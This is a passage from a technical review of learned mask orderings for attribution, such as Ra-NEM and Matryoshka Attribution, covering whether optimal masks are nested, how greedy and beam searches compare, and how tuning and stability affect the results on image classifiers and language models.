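A second test replaced parts of the image with zeros in each method's order and measured how much had to be replaced before the classifier's predicted class changed. On ResNet-50, Ra-NEM needed 16.8 per cent of the image, RISE 24.2 and Integrated Gradients 31.3. On ConvNeXt, the figures were 21.2, 43.8 and 53.2 per cent. Ra-NEM's orderings therefore worked well for removing evidence on these two classifiers, even though training rewarded only preserving it. Møller and colleagues did not report this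 test for VGG16.

Ra-NEM's scores are meaningful only as a ranking. Revealing a pixel with twice another's score does not necessarily raise the output twice as much.

### Matryoshka Attribution: ranking parts of a language model

Arora and colleagues named their method Matryoshka Attribution, after the nested dolls. It ranks parts of a language model, such as attention heads, multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, or the connections between them. The ordering therefore shows where in the network a computation takes place, not which words or pixels matter.

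The arithmetic is the same as for an image mask. Each example is a pair of similar inputs with different correct answers. A component with a mask value of 1 computes its normal output for the first input. A value of 0 replaces that output with the one the component produced for the second input, which serves as the reference. Values in between blend the two outputs. The method learns one score per component for a whole task, whereas Ra-NEM produces a new ordering for every image.

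All scores start at zero. Each step draws one pair and one mask size, chosen uniformly from one component to all but one. Sigmoid top-k turns the scores into a mask, the model runs with that mask, and an optimiser adjusts the scores so that the model favours the correct answer for the first input. This version uses no Gumbel noise or straight-through estimator.

Arora and colleagues evaluated the orderings on the circuit-localisation part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. A circuit is a small set of components responsible for a behaviour. The benchmark has 12 combinations of model and task, drawn from four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It keeps the top-ranked components, in sets ranging from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the total, and replaces the others completely. It then measures how strongly the model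 prefers the correct answer to the alternative, and rescales this margin so that 0 is the value with no components kept and 1 is the value for the full model. The benchmark score is the area under the curve of the rescaled margin against the percentage of components kept.

Matryoshka Attribution came first on the official leaderboard when ranking connections, averaging 5.6 on a secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led for every combination of model and task, by 46 to 343 per cent. Although training used soft masks, the benchmark uses binary ones, so the result doesn't depend on partly replaced components.

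A score of 5.6 means that the selected components produce a margin for the correct answer more than five times the full model's, averaged over the sizes. This is probably because the ordering puts components that work against the correct answer last. The benchmark gives higher scores to components that push strongly towards an answer, so a high score doesn't mean that they closely match the model's original behaviour.

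Arora and colleagues tested some variants that are relevant to the design of Ra-NEM. When ranking heads and blocks, the standard method averaged 2.06 on the validation set. Binary masks with a straight-through estimator averaged 1.96, and for connections they did slightly better than soft masks, 6.88 against 6.59. Adding Gumbel noise to the binary version lowered its score in all 12 combinations, to an average of about 1.6. Treating $c_k$ as a constant in the gradient calculation also lowered the average score, to 1.39, so the competition between regions near the cut-off seems to matter. The noise might still help Ra-NEM, which trains a network on thousands of images, but Møller and colleagues did not test a version without it.

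### One experiment with image patches

Arora and colleagues also applied the method to a single photograph of a dog and a cat, using a vision transformer. This experiment does rank input regions, which are 196 square patches. Each hidden patch was replaced with its own average colour. The output to preserve was the score for the dog's breed (basenji) minus the score for "Siamese cat". Training took 2,000 steps, with a budget distribution that favoured small masks.

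The dog's face and paws ranked highest and the cat's face and ears lowest. About 2 per cent of the patches, roughly four, were enough to make "basenji" the classifier's top class. The normalised area under the curve, measured over the logarithm of mask size, was 5.2, higher than for the four other methods compared.

The full picture had a dog score of 8.14 and a cat score of 7.59, and the normalisation divides by the difference, which is only 0.55. An average of 5.2 therefore corresponds to a lead of about 2.9 for the dog. A mask can easily exceed the full picture's lead by hiding the cat. Arora and colleagues describe the result only as evidence that the method can optimise its objective on this image. The result doesn't show how well the method would rank patches across many images or compare with Ra-NEM.

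### The first step gives a form of Integrated Gradients

Matryoshka Attribution has an exact link to an older method that doesn't learn a mask at all. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the Integrated Gradients value of a feature as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(r + t(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the input changes in a straight line from the reference $r$ to the original $x$. The method averages the gradient with respect to each feature along this line and multiplies the average by that feature's total change. The resulting values add up to $f(x) - f(r)$, a property called completeness. For $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, with the input $(1, 1)$ and the reference $(0, 0)$, the gradient with respect to each feature is $t$, which averages 0.5 along the line. Each feature therefore receives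 0.5, and the two values add up to the full change of 1.

Each point on the line is also a masked input, with a mask value of $t$ in every region. Write $g_i(t)$ for the effect of making region $i$ slightly more visible at that point. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt .$$

Matryoshka Attribution visits the same points in its first step. All the scores are zero, so sigmoid top-k must give every region the same mask value, $k/d$. The budget doesn't select any regions yet and only fades the whole input. With $t = k/d$, the gradient for a score becomes

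$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i} = t(1-t)\,\big[g_i(t) - \bar g(t)\big],$$

where $\bar g(t)$ is now the plain average over regions. If every budget is equally likely, averaging over $k$ gives, for large $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_k\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i}\right] \approx \frac{1}{6}\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,\big[g_i(t) - \bar g(t)\big]\,dt .$$

The factor of 6 makes the weights $6t(1-t)$ integrate to 1. The expected first step of ordinary gradient ascent therefore changes the scores in proportion to the Integrated Gradients values, computed with these weights along the path, minus their average over regions. Subtracting the average centres the scores but doesn't change their order.

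A log-uniform budget distribution draws size $k$ with probability proportional to $1/k$, so it favours small masks. This adds a factor of $1/t$ to the path weight, which cancels the $t$ in $t(1-t)$ and gives $2(1-t)$ after normalisation. The table gives the share of the total weight on the faintest tenth of the path, where $t$ is below 0.1.

| Method | Path weight | Share of weight below t = .1 |
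|---|---|---|
| Uniform budgets | $6t(1-t)$ | 2.8% |
| Ordinary Integrated Gradients | 1 | 10% |
| Log-uniform budgets | $2(1-t)$ | 19% |

This choice can change which region ranks first. Take a model with three regions whose output is

$$f = .3\,m_A + .7\,m_B m_C .$$

Region A helps by itself, while B and C help only together. On the path, $g_A$ is always .3, while $g_B$ and $g_C$ are both $.7t$. With uniform budgets, the weighted averages are .30 for A and .35 for B and C, so B and C rank above A. With log-uniform budgets, the averages for B and C fall to .23, so A ranks first.

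The exact link holds only for the first step of ordinary gradient ascent. After that, the scores differ and begin to affect which regions the masks keep. Arora and colleagues' main results also use Adam, which rescales each gradient. With Adam's usual settings, the first step changes every score by about the same amount, and only the direction of the change depends on whether the region helps more than average.

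The later steps, which repeatedly update the scores and test new masks, add much more than reweighting the path does. In ranking heads and blocks on the benchmark's validation set, Integrated Gradients with ten points on the path averaged 1.30, a version with learning switched off averaged 1.33, and the trained version reached 2.06.

### Where the choice of sparsity goes

Møller and colleagues write that Ra-NEM removes the need to specify a trade-off between complexity and accuracy. It does remove a weight that users would otherwise tune, but as in Saliency as a Schedule, equal weights on all sizes are also a choice. For a budget distribution $p(k)$, training aims to maximise

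$$\sum_k p(k)\, f(S_k),$$

and changing $p(k)$ can change the best ordering. The next table compares two orders from the four-region example, with the better total for each set of weights in bold.

| Weights on sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 | A, B, C, D | B, C, A, D |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | **3.05** | 2.95 |
| 1, 2, 1, 1 | 3.65 | **3.75** |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | **1.37** | 1.17 |

With equal weights, A comes first. Doubling the weight on size two puts B or C first, because the pair BC scores .20 more than AB, and twice that gain exceeds the .30 lost at size one. B or C comes first whenever size two has more than 1.5 times the weight of size one. The log-uniform weights in the last row favour A more clearly than equal weights do. The classifier and the masks are the same in every row.

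Putting all the weight on one size turns the objective into an area constraint. If training used only budgets of two, the best ordering would start with B and C, even in the modified example where BC scores .70 and no lambda selects it. But the objective would not determine which of them comes first or how to rank A and D. A broader distribution determines the whole ordering but requires compromises between sizes.

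Arora and colleagues' benchmark results show the same trade-off. The official score measures area on a linear scale, so half of it comes from masks that keep more than half of the components, and only a tenth from masks that keep less than a tenth. Arora and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, compactness, which averages how often the selected components favor the correct answer over the logarithm of mask size, so each doubling of the size counts equally.

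The table shows both measures for connections and for individual neurons. The connection results are averaged over the benchmark's 12 combinations on its validation set, and the neuron results are averaged over eight further tasks on a test set.

| Components | Method | Benchmark area | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Uniform budgets | **6.59** | .83 |
| Connections | Log-uniform budgets | 6.29 | .92 |
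| Connections | Integrated Gradients | 1.61 | **.94** |
| Neurons | Uniform budgets | **6.22** | .56 |
| Neurons | Log-uniform budgets | 3.90 | **.62** |
| Neurons | Integrated Gradients | 1.47 | .60 |

Log-uniform budgets improved compactness for both connections and neurons, but reduced the benchmark area slightly for connections and by more than a third for neurons. Each distribution did better on the measure that weights mask sizes similarly. Integrated Gradients, which does not train on budgets, was far behind on area but close to the log-uniform version on compactness, where it was slightly ahead for connections. A user who wants only a small circuit may therefore gain little from learning the ordering.

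For images, a log-uniform distribution also depends on how finely the method divides the picture. About 17 per cent of draws keep 1 per cent of the image or less when there are 196 patches, compared with about 60 per cent when there are 50,176 pixels. Uniform budgets avoid this because about 1 per cent of draws fall in that range at any fine resolution, but they provide very little training on the small masks that people are most likely to look at.

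## Whether the best small masks lie inside the best large ones

Every ordering of regions produces nested masks, because its first three regions include its first two. Whether the best masks at each size are nested depends on the network and the image. The extremal perturbations method searches for each mask separately, so it doesn't require the masks to be nested. But a method that learns one ordering can give the best mask at every size only if those masks are nested.

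### Two properties called monotonicity

Researchers use "monotonicity" for two different properties. Fong and colleagues use it for score monotonicity, meaning that the score of the best mask rises with its area. Møller and colleagues use it for nestedness, meaning that the best set of each size contains the best set one size smaller. The four-region example has score monotonicity because the scores of its best masks, A, BC, ABC and ABCD, rise from .50 to .80, .95 and 1.00. It does not have nestedness because BC does not contain A.

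The best masks can also be nested when revealing more of the input sometimes lowers the score. Suppose three regions add .50, .30 and −.10 to the score, whatever else is visible. The best masks add the regions in that order, but the score falls from .80 to .70 when the third one appears. That region might show something typical of another class.

Score monotonicity is usually easier to satisfy than nestedness. It can fail only if every region left to add to the best mask of some size would lower the score. Otherwise, the enlarged mask scores at least as high, and so does the best mask of its size. Nestedness fails whenever the best mask of a larger size leaves out a region that was in the best smaller mask.

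### What a single ordering gives up

Any mask can come first in an ordering, with its regions at the top and the rest below. Nesting therefore costs nothing if only one size matters. The cost appears when the same ordering has to serve several sizes:

| | One region | Two regions | Three regions | Regions needed to reach .75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best mask of each size | .50 | .80 | .95 | 2 |
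| Order A, B, C, D | .50 | .60 | .95 | 3 |
| Order B, C, A, D | .20 | .80 | .95 | 2 |

An ordering that starts with A scores .60 at size two instead of .80. It also needs three regions to reach .75, so the explanation covers three quarters of the image when half would be enough. Starting with B and C avoids both problems, but then the first region scores only .20, and it takes two regions to reach .50, which A reaches alone.

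An ordering can miss almost all of the achievable score at a given size. Suppose region A scores .01 alone, while regions B and C each score 0 alone but 1.00 together. An ordering that starts with A, the best single region, scores about .01 at size two, while the best pair scores 1.00.

If revealing a region never lowers the score, the extra area has a limit. One ordering within that limit starts with the best mask of size one, then adds any new regions from the best masks of sizes two, four, eight and so on. It covers the best mask of size eight after at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 regions. For any size $k$, the next power of two is less than $2k$, so the ordering reaches the best $k$-region score with fewer than $4k$ regions. An explanation that could have covered 5 per cent of an image would cover less than 20 per cent. Real classifiers don't fully meet the condition, because revealing an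 irrelevant region sometimes lowers the score.

### When one ordering is best at every size

Møller and colleagues prove that if the best sets are nested, maximising the area under the insertion curve finds all of them. Let $T_k$ be the best set of size $k$, and $S_k$ the first $k$ regions of some ordering. No set of size $k$ scores higher than $T_k$, so

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(S_k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(T_k).$$

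If the best sets are nested, an ordering that starts with $T_1$ and adds the one new region in each larger set reaches the upper limit. Any other ordering that reaches the limit must also match the best score at every size, because no set can score above the best for its size to offset a lower score at another size.

The same proof works for unequal weights, so if the best sets are nested, one ordering is optimal for every budget distribution that gives each size some weight. Comparing budget distributions therefore tests nesting indirectly. When Arora and colleagues ranked a language model's neurons, uniform budgets gave a much larger benchmark area than log-uniform budgets. With nested best sets and a perfect search, the two areas would have been equal. But log-uniform training rarely tests large masks, so incomplete training could also explain the difference.

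If scores are additive, the best masks are always nested, because the best set of size $k$ is the $k$ regions that add the most. The same is true if the output is an increasing function of an additive score, like the probability from a logistic regression. But the best masks can also be nested when scores aren't additive. If BC scored .55 in the example, the best masks could be A, AB, ABC and ABCD, which are nested, even though AB scores .60 and A and B separately score .50 and .20, which add up to .70.

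Møller and colleagues also argue that any method that reports a single heat map implicitly assumes nestedness, since otherwise it would have to report a different map for each size. This is true if the brightest $k$ regions are meant to be the best $k$ regions for every $k$, but a heat map can mean something else. The Shapley value, for example, is a region's average effect on the score over all the orders in which the regions could be added. In the four-region example, it is .355 for A, .305 for B and for C, and .035 for D. These values add up to the full score of 1.00 and don't depend on nestedness. Although A has the highest value, that doesn't mean the best pair must include A.

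Møller and colleagues concede that nestedness is "arguably unrealistic" for many real models, but add that Ra-NEM doesn't require it in practice. Training can find an ordering that does well on average across sizes, though the first $k$ regions in that ordering may not be the best $k$.

### Evidence from scores and from the masks themselves

Fong and colleagues found that scores rose with mask area in 98.45 per cent of images. This supports only the claim that larger masks score higher, not that the best small masks lie inside the best large ones. Scores would also rise with area in the four-region example, where the best masks are not nested.

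The test was also easy to pass because it compared only areas below the extremal area. An image whose extremal area was 5 or 10 per cent, the two smallest areas searched, passed automatically because it had at most one smaller area. The test also did not count any fall in the score at larger areas, such as the porcupine's.

Arora and colleagues measured nestedness directly, but in language models. They used two mask-learning methods to select attention heads and MLP blocks. DBM penalises the sum of the mask values, and Node Pruning trains towards a target sparsity. They trained each method separately at six to nine sparsity levels for each of 12 model-task combinations. For every pair of levels, they calculated the share of the smaller mask's components that also appeared in the larger mask.

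The average was .97 for DBM and .90 for Node Pruning. Both methods reached 1.00 on GPT-2 small. Their lowest values, .90 and .80, were for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions. These values are high, given that neither method requires its small masks to lie inside its large ones.

The overlap figures are harder to interpret because Arora and colleagues don't report a chance level alongside them. A larger mask that keeps 90 per cent of the components will contain about 90 per cent of a smaller mask chosen at random. An overlap of .90 would be much stronger evidence of nesting if the larger mask kept only 10 per cent.

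Averaging over all pairs of masks can also hide a clear failure. The four-region example scores .83 on this measure because the smaller mask lies inside the larger in five of its six pairs of best masks. The remaining pair is A and BC, the best masks of sizes one and two, which have no region in common.

A sparsity penalty can hide a failure of nesting by skipping a size. If the pair BC scores .70, for example, a penalty sweep skips it and returns A, ABC and ABCD. These three masks are nested, but the best masks of all four sizes are not, because BC does not contain A.

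Another of Arora and colleagues' results suggests that nesting lowered scores little in their setting. For each size in the benchmark, they chose a DBM or Node Pruning mask no larger than that size, without requiring the chosen masks to be nested. Matryoshka Attribution's single ordering still scored higher than each method, by .21 on average. Its average score was about 2.06. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nesting, because the methods also train differently and the chosen masks were sometimes smaller than the benchmark allowed.

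These results may not carry over to image masks, because each language-model mask covers a whole task, while an image mask usually explains one picture. In their only image experiment, Arora and colleagues learned one ordering, so the masks were nested by design. Fong and colleagues' separate image masks would allow a direct test of nesting, but Fong and colleagues compared only the scores.

Such a test would have to measure the loss in score as well as the overlap. In a picture of two similar dogs, the 5 per cent mask might cover one dog's face and the 10 per cent mask the other's. The masks would not overlap, but an ordering that kept the first dog's face and added more of the same dog might score just as well.

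### Diminishing and increasing returns

Some patterns in the scores limit the cost of nesting. A score has diminishing returns, or is submodular, if a region adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains it:

$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T) \qquad \text{for } S \subseteq T,\ i \notin T.$$

Redundant evidence often behaves this way. For example, a dog's second eye may add little once the first is visible.

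A greedy search starts with nothing visible and repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. *Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser and colleagues, which guarantees that the greedy set of size $k$ scores at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best score for that size. The theorem requires diminishing returns, a score of zero when nothing is visible, and a score that never falls when a region is added. Greedy search never removes a region, so a single ordering of the regions gives a set with this guarantee at every size.

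The best masks may still not be nested. Suppose an object has six recognisable features, and the score is the share of them that is visible, which has diminishing returns. Region A shows features 1, 2, 4 and 5, B shows 1, 2 and 3, and C shows 4, 5 and 6. A is the best single region, with a score of .67, but the best pair is BC, with 1.00. Greedy search picks A first and ends up with AB or AC, which score .83, below the best pair but well above the guaranteed .63.

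In the original four-region example, C adds .20 on its own but .60 when B is already visible, so the example doesn't have diminishing returns and the guarantee doesn't apply. Greedy search still gets 75 per cent of the best score at size two. In the earlier example where B and C score nothing separately and 1.00 together, greedy search gets only about 1 per cent of the best score.

With increasing returns, a region adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one inside it. The masks that a sparsity penalty selects are then nested, and lowering lambda only adds regions. Let $S$ be the best mask at a high lambda and $T$ the best mask at a lower one, and suppose $S$ has some regions that $T$ lacks. These regions must add at least the high lambda per region to the rest of $S$, or dropping them would improve $S$. With increasing returns, they would add at least as much to $T$, where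 the penalty per region is lower. Adding them would therefore improve $T$, which is impossible because $T$ is already the best mask at the lower lambda.

But the best masks of every size may still not be nested. Take the earlier model in which A helps alone and B and C help only together:

$$f = .3\,m_A + .7\,m_B m_C .$$

The penalty selects no regions when lambda is above .35, BC when it is between .30 and .35, and ABC when it is below .30. These masks are nested only because the penalty never selects A, the best single region.

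The original four-region example combines the two patterns. B adds less when A is visible and more when C is visible, so even the penalised masks aren't nested, and A drops out when lambda falls below 0.30.

### Greedy orderings

Chen and colleagues' 2024 method uses greedy search to rank parts of an image. It divides the image into patches, groups them using an existing heat map, and repeatedly adds the group that most improves an objective with four parts. These measure:

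- the model's confidence
- how different the selected groups are from one another
- how closely the network's features for the selected groups match the target
- how far the features move from the target when the selected groups are removed

Chen and colleagues present a proof that this objective has diminishing returns and never falls as groups are added, assuming each added group is "contributing to model interpretation". That condition is hard to check, and two of the objective's terms give reason to doubt the result. The diversity term sums each group's distance to its nearest neighbour. For two groups at a distance of 1, it equals 2, but adding a copy of one of them reduces it to 1. The last term is meant to capture groups that do little alone but matter together, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Even if the proof holds, the 63 per cent guarantee applies to the combined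 objective, not the class score.

The extended method no longer relies on this guarantee. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) states that the revised objective is not submodular, because regions can reinforce or interfere with one another. It justifies the greedy search by its results instead, reporting insertion scores 36.3 per cent higher on average than those of earlier methods. These results show that greedy orderings can perform well, but not how close they come to the best mask of each size.

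The new method, LiMA, builds the ordering from both ends. At each step it adds the most useful region to the front, then puts one of the least useful remaining regions at the back. With 49 regions, this takes 805 evaluations of the objective instead of 1,225. But early choices are still a problem. If the objective were just the class score in the four-region example, LiMA would still put A first and miss BC.

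Chen and colleagues also counted the steps at which the model's response changed by more than .5 as LiMA revealed each of 1,000 correctly classified images. Such steps were more common in the models with more parameters or more pretraining data. In a separate comparison, drops of more than .5 were more common in misclassified images than in correctly classified ones. They caution that a large change can come from one strong region and doesn't prove that regions work together. But the drops show that revealing more of an image can lower the response, which violates one of the theorem's conditions if the response is the score.

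Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use greedy search in the opposite direction. They start with the whole input and repeatedly replace a feature with its average value, each time choosing the one whose replacement lowers the output least. The features that last longest rank highest. They then take just enough features from the top of this ranking for the output to reach a stated threshold, and call these a sufficient input subset.

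In the four-region example, backward search removes D and then A, leaving BC, the pair that forward search misses. Carter and colleagues prefer this direction because it tests each feature while the features it interacts with are still visible. They consider diminishing returns an inappropriate assumption for learned models. Their method finds the best set of its size when the output is an increasing function of an additive score, but in that case the best sets are nested anyway.

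Backward search has its own weakness at small sizes. With a threshold of .50, it returns BC, even though A reaches .50 alone. BC is minimal in the sense that removing either B or C takes it below the threshold, but it isn't the smallest sufficient set.

Carter and colleagues partly address this by continuing the search. After finding BC, the method hides both regions and starts again with A and D, which together score .52. It removes D and returns A as a second sufficient set. D alone scores only .05, so the search stops. The method thus returns two separate sets without ranking A against B. On a beer review that a model had rated positively for aroma, it found three separate groups of words, each sufficient on its own.

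### Images with several sufficient sets

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches and looked for alternative sufficient sets of patches. Each set had to preserve at least 90 per cent of VGG's confidence in its prediction and contain no smaller set that also did so.

Their main method was beam search, which develops several candidate sets at once. It adds a patch to each candidate, tests the results and keeps the 3 or 15 best, depending on the version. A beam search that starts with A, B and C as separate candidates would find BC in the four-region example, because it doesn't have to build on A.

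For about 80 per cent of images, beam search found a sufficient set of 10 patches or fewer, about a fifth of the image. Heat maps from Grad-CAM and I-GOS found one that small for only about 50 per cent. Neither heat map was optimised to rank patches at every size, so this gap doesn't measure how much is lost by requiring small masks to lie inside larger ones. A better single ordering might close much of it.

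Shitole and colleagues report an average of up to 1.87 sufficient sets per image when the sets share no patches, and 4.51 when any two may share one. But their breakdown by image, for the same search with no shared patches, implies an average of only about 1.2, since 79 per cent of images had one set and 18 per cent had two to four. Images with more than one separate sufficient set may therefore be typical, or they may make up only about a fifth of the total. A later summary by the same group, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers*, says only that a significant number of images have several paths to a confident prediction.

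The best masks can be nested even when several sets are sufficient. If two faces in a picture support the prediction equally well, an ordering can start with either face and lose nothing. Nesting fails when the best larger mask leaves out evidence that the best small mask contains, as when A is best at a small size and BC at a larger one.

Shitole and colleagues' structured attention graphs show several minimal sufficient sets side by side, along with how the confidence changes as patches are removed one at a time from each set. For a photograph of a goldfinch, for example, three different regions were each enough for a confident prediction. In a user study, 100 participants saw two versions of an image with different parts hidden and chose which one the classifier would score higher. Those who had the graphs were correct significantly more often than those who had ordinary heat maps.

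## Tuning, stability and cost

Using one ordering for every mask size can lower the score at some sizes. The main argument for accepting lower scores is that a single ordering saves tuning. Møller and colleagues say that Ra-NEM's loss has no weights to adjust when the classifier changes, and Arora and colleagues object that penalised mask learning needs a lot of manual tuning. But nested methods have settings too, so they may only replace one kind of tuning with another. Three studies compare a nested method with a penalised one on the same models, but in each study the methods differ in more than how they treat sparsity.

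### One penalised mask or five nested masks

Zhang and McMillan replaced the five nested masks of Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) with a single mask and a plain L1 penalty. They used both versions to explain VGG16 on ImageNet images, with a gradient filter, which blocks search steps that would push the network's internal activations away from their values on the original image. The table gives the area under the insertion curve at each penalty weight.

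| Weight | One mask, L1 penalty | Five nested masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not tested | **.513** |
| .1 | .328 | .512 |
| .01 | **.464** | .500 |
| .001 | .213 | .339 |
| no constraint | .127 | not tested |

For the single mask, the weight sets the penalty for each pixel included, so it determines how large the mask becomes. In the nested version, the weight only keeps the masks at their target sizes, so any large enough value should work. A weight of .001 is probably too weak, since a mask can then exceed its target by one percentage point if that raises the class score by half a point.

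Sarpong and Commey say that area constraints avoid sensitivity to lambda, and these results partly support them. Changing the nested version's weight from its default of .1 to .01 or 1 changes the insertion score by at most .012. Changing the single mask's weight by a factor of ten from its best tested value lowers the score by .136 in one direction and .251 in the other. The precision of Enguehard's time-series masks also fell sharply on either side of the best penalty.

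At the best tested weights, the nested version leads by only .049. The true gap could be smaller, because the tested penalties are ten times apart and a better one may lie between them. Zhang and McMillan also don't state how many steps the single mask received.

The comparison also doesn't show that nesting itself helped. The nested method uses five masks instead of one, and a set of target areas instead of a penalty on mask area. The insertion curve also favors a method trained on several mask sizes, because it tests many sizes. A better control would have averaged five masks with the same target areas, each optimized separately.

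The filter also needs tuning. Applying it only to the first four layers raised the nested version's insertion score from .512 to .550, and applying it only to the later layers lowered the score to .430. Both changes are larger than any produced by varying the area weight between .01 and 1.

### Predicting one mask or an ordering

The method most similar to Ra-NEM is NEMt, which trains a masking network to predict a single soft mask. Møller and colleagues used the same network architecture for both methods and trained each for 10 passes through 10,000 images. NEMt's loss has a weight that controls the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and they set it to 1/50 for all four classifiers. The scores below are the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

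| Classifier | Ra-NEM score | NEMt score | Ra-NEM training | NEMt training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | **.607** | .505 | 700 s | 335 s |
| ConvNeXt | **.468** | .440 | 869 s | 360 s |
| VGG16 | **.395** | .304 | 980 s | 437 s |
| Vision transformer | **.506** | .443 | 913 s | 403 s |

Ra-NEM leads on every classifier, by .028 to .102. Møller and colleagues report its lead on ConvNeXt as .095 in their text but .028 in their table. They do not include its lead on VGG16 among the differences they call highly significant.

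The methods also differ in other ways. Ra-NEM trains with binary masks, tests six masks per image at each step, and optimises something close to the test score. NEMt's masks aren't meant to rank pixels. Møller and colleagues also report no other values for NEMt's weight, so better tuning might have closed some of the gap.

The number of masks seems to explain most of Ra-NEM's lead on ResNet-50. With one mask per image, Ra-NEM scored .520, only .015 above NEMt. That gap is smaller than the spread across five runs of the standard version, which scored from .581 to .602. Those runs averaged .591, so the published .607 looks like a slightly lucky run.

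The extra masks are still an advantage of learning an ordering, because each one tests the ordering at a new size. NEMt predicts only one mask per image, so repeating the test would add little except a different reference.

### One ordering or a sweep of penalised masks

Arora and colleagues tested DBM and Node Pruning, the two penalised methods whose masks were nearly nested, both with a single tuned sparsity setting and with a sweep that uses a separate mask for each size where possible. The table compares these results with those of Matryoshka Attribution, using average benchmark areas on the test set for attention heads and MLP blocks.

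| Method | Training steps per task | Benchmark area |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 | 2.06 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, longer training | 5,000 | **2.30** |
| DBM, one setting | 3,000 | 1.47 |
| Node Pruning, one setting | 3,000 | 1.62 |
| DBM, sweep | about 23,000 | 1.85 |
| Node Pruning, sweep | about 27,000 | 1.85 |

The single ordering beat both tuned masks on all 12 combinations of model and task. The sweep closed 64 per cent of the gap for DBM and 52 per cent for Node Pruning, so much of the single masks' disadvantage came from testing them at sizes they weren't trained for.

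Nesting can't explain the remaining gap of .21, because a perfect separate search at each size would do at least as well as an ordering. The training differs, and the sweep is also at a disadvantage because it scores zero at any size for which none of its masks is small enough.

Arora and colleagues estimate that the sweep takes about 50 times as much compute as their method, Matryoshka Attribution. The sweep needs up to nine runs of 3,000 steps each, while Matryoshka Attribution needs one run of 500 steps. Only the reduction in runs comes directly from using one ordering for all sizes. Even the longer version of Matryoshka Attribution, with ten times as many steps, takes only about a fifth as much compute as a sweep.

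In a comparison on the connections between components, both methods trained for 5,000 steps, so training length does not explain the difference in their scores. Matryoshka Attribution scored 6.59 on the validation set, and Edge Pruning, the version of Node Pruning for connections, scored 2.53. But Edge Pruning aimed to remove 99 per cent of the connections, which was bound to hurt its score on a benchmark that favours large masks.

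### Stability when the settings change

A method that needs little tuning should also give similar maps when its settings change slightly. The review *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) lists four settings that users of early penalised masks must choose to balance the effect on the output, the size of the mask and its smoothness.

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how much such choices matter. On 1,735 ImageNet images, they compared each method's default heat map with maps made after changing one setting. For Fong and Vedaldi's penalised mask, they changed the blur radius from 10 to 5 or 30, the number of search steps from 300 to 10, 150 or 450, and the random seed that sets the starting mask. The maps were sensitive to all three, and a larger blur radius scattered the marked regions more widely. They did not vary the sparsity weight,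 lambda, so their study doesn't show whether it is the most troublesome setting.

Part of the instability came from the classifier. With the same explanation method, maps were much more stable for classifiers trained against small adversarial changes to the image than for ordinary ones. Those classifiers were also less accurate, with the ResNet-50 version at 56.3 per cent compared with 75.6 per cent for the ordinary one, so choosing a model for its stable explanations could mean accepting much lower accuracy.

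Bansal and colleagues also found that average scores over a dataset can hide large changes in individual maps. This limits what the later studies of nested methods can show. Zhang and McMillan, for example, report that EQO's average insertion score rose only from .512 to .518 when they tripled the number of steps, and fell to .491 when they halved it. The average is stable, but the explanation a user sees for a single photograph might still change.

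### Stability across random choices

Zhang and McMillan compared individual maps to test the effect of randomness. EQO fills hidden pixels with a new random colour at every step, so they ran it on 100 images with three different sequences of colours. They then took the top 20 per cent of pixels in each map and divided the number that two maps shared by the number that appeared in either.

This overlap averaged .913 with the stricter version of the gradient filter and .842 with a looser one, which means the two maps shared about 95 and 91 per cent of their top pixels, respectively. Both values are high compared with the overlap of about .11 expected from two randomly chosen fifths of an image, but the difference between them suggests that the filter contributes to the stability. The test included no single-mask method, so it can't show that nesting makes maps more repeatable.

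Published evidence on the stability of the trained methods concerns their scores, and similar average scores don't guarantee similar maps. Ra-NEM's scores differed by at most .021 across five training runs. When Arora and colleagues trained Matryoshka Attribution with three random seeds, its average benchmark area had a standard deviation of .038. Scores on most individual tasks varied even less. The main exception was a question-answering task with Llama 3.1 8B, where the published run scored 2.99 but the three runs averaged 2.50. One run is therefore enough to compare average performance, but not always enough to support a claim about a single task.

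### Stability under input noise

A map can also change when the input changes. Møller and colleagues added small amounts of noise to 100 images and measured how much each method's map changed on average. Lower values in the table mean more stable maps, and the best result for each classifier is in bold. They called extremal perturbations "Smooth Pixel Mask" and fixed the area at 10 per cent.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
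|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | .204 | .168 | **.179** | **.058** |
| NEMt | **.169** | .532 | .603 | .246 |
| Schulz and colleagues | .184 | **.079** | .305 | not tested |
| RISE | .263 | .395 | .354 | .438 |
| Extremal perturbations | .729 | .744 | .670 | .777 |

Ra-NEM averaged .152 over the four classifiers, and extremal perturbations averaged .730. The ordering and the trained network probably both contribute to this difference. Ra-NEM applies the same learned function to the clean and the noisy image, whereas extremal perturbations start a new search for each. NEMt also uses a trained network, and it was more stable than extremal perturbations on every classifier even though it predicts only one mask.

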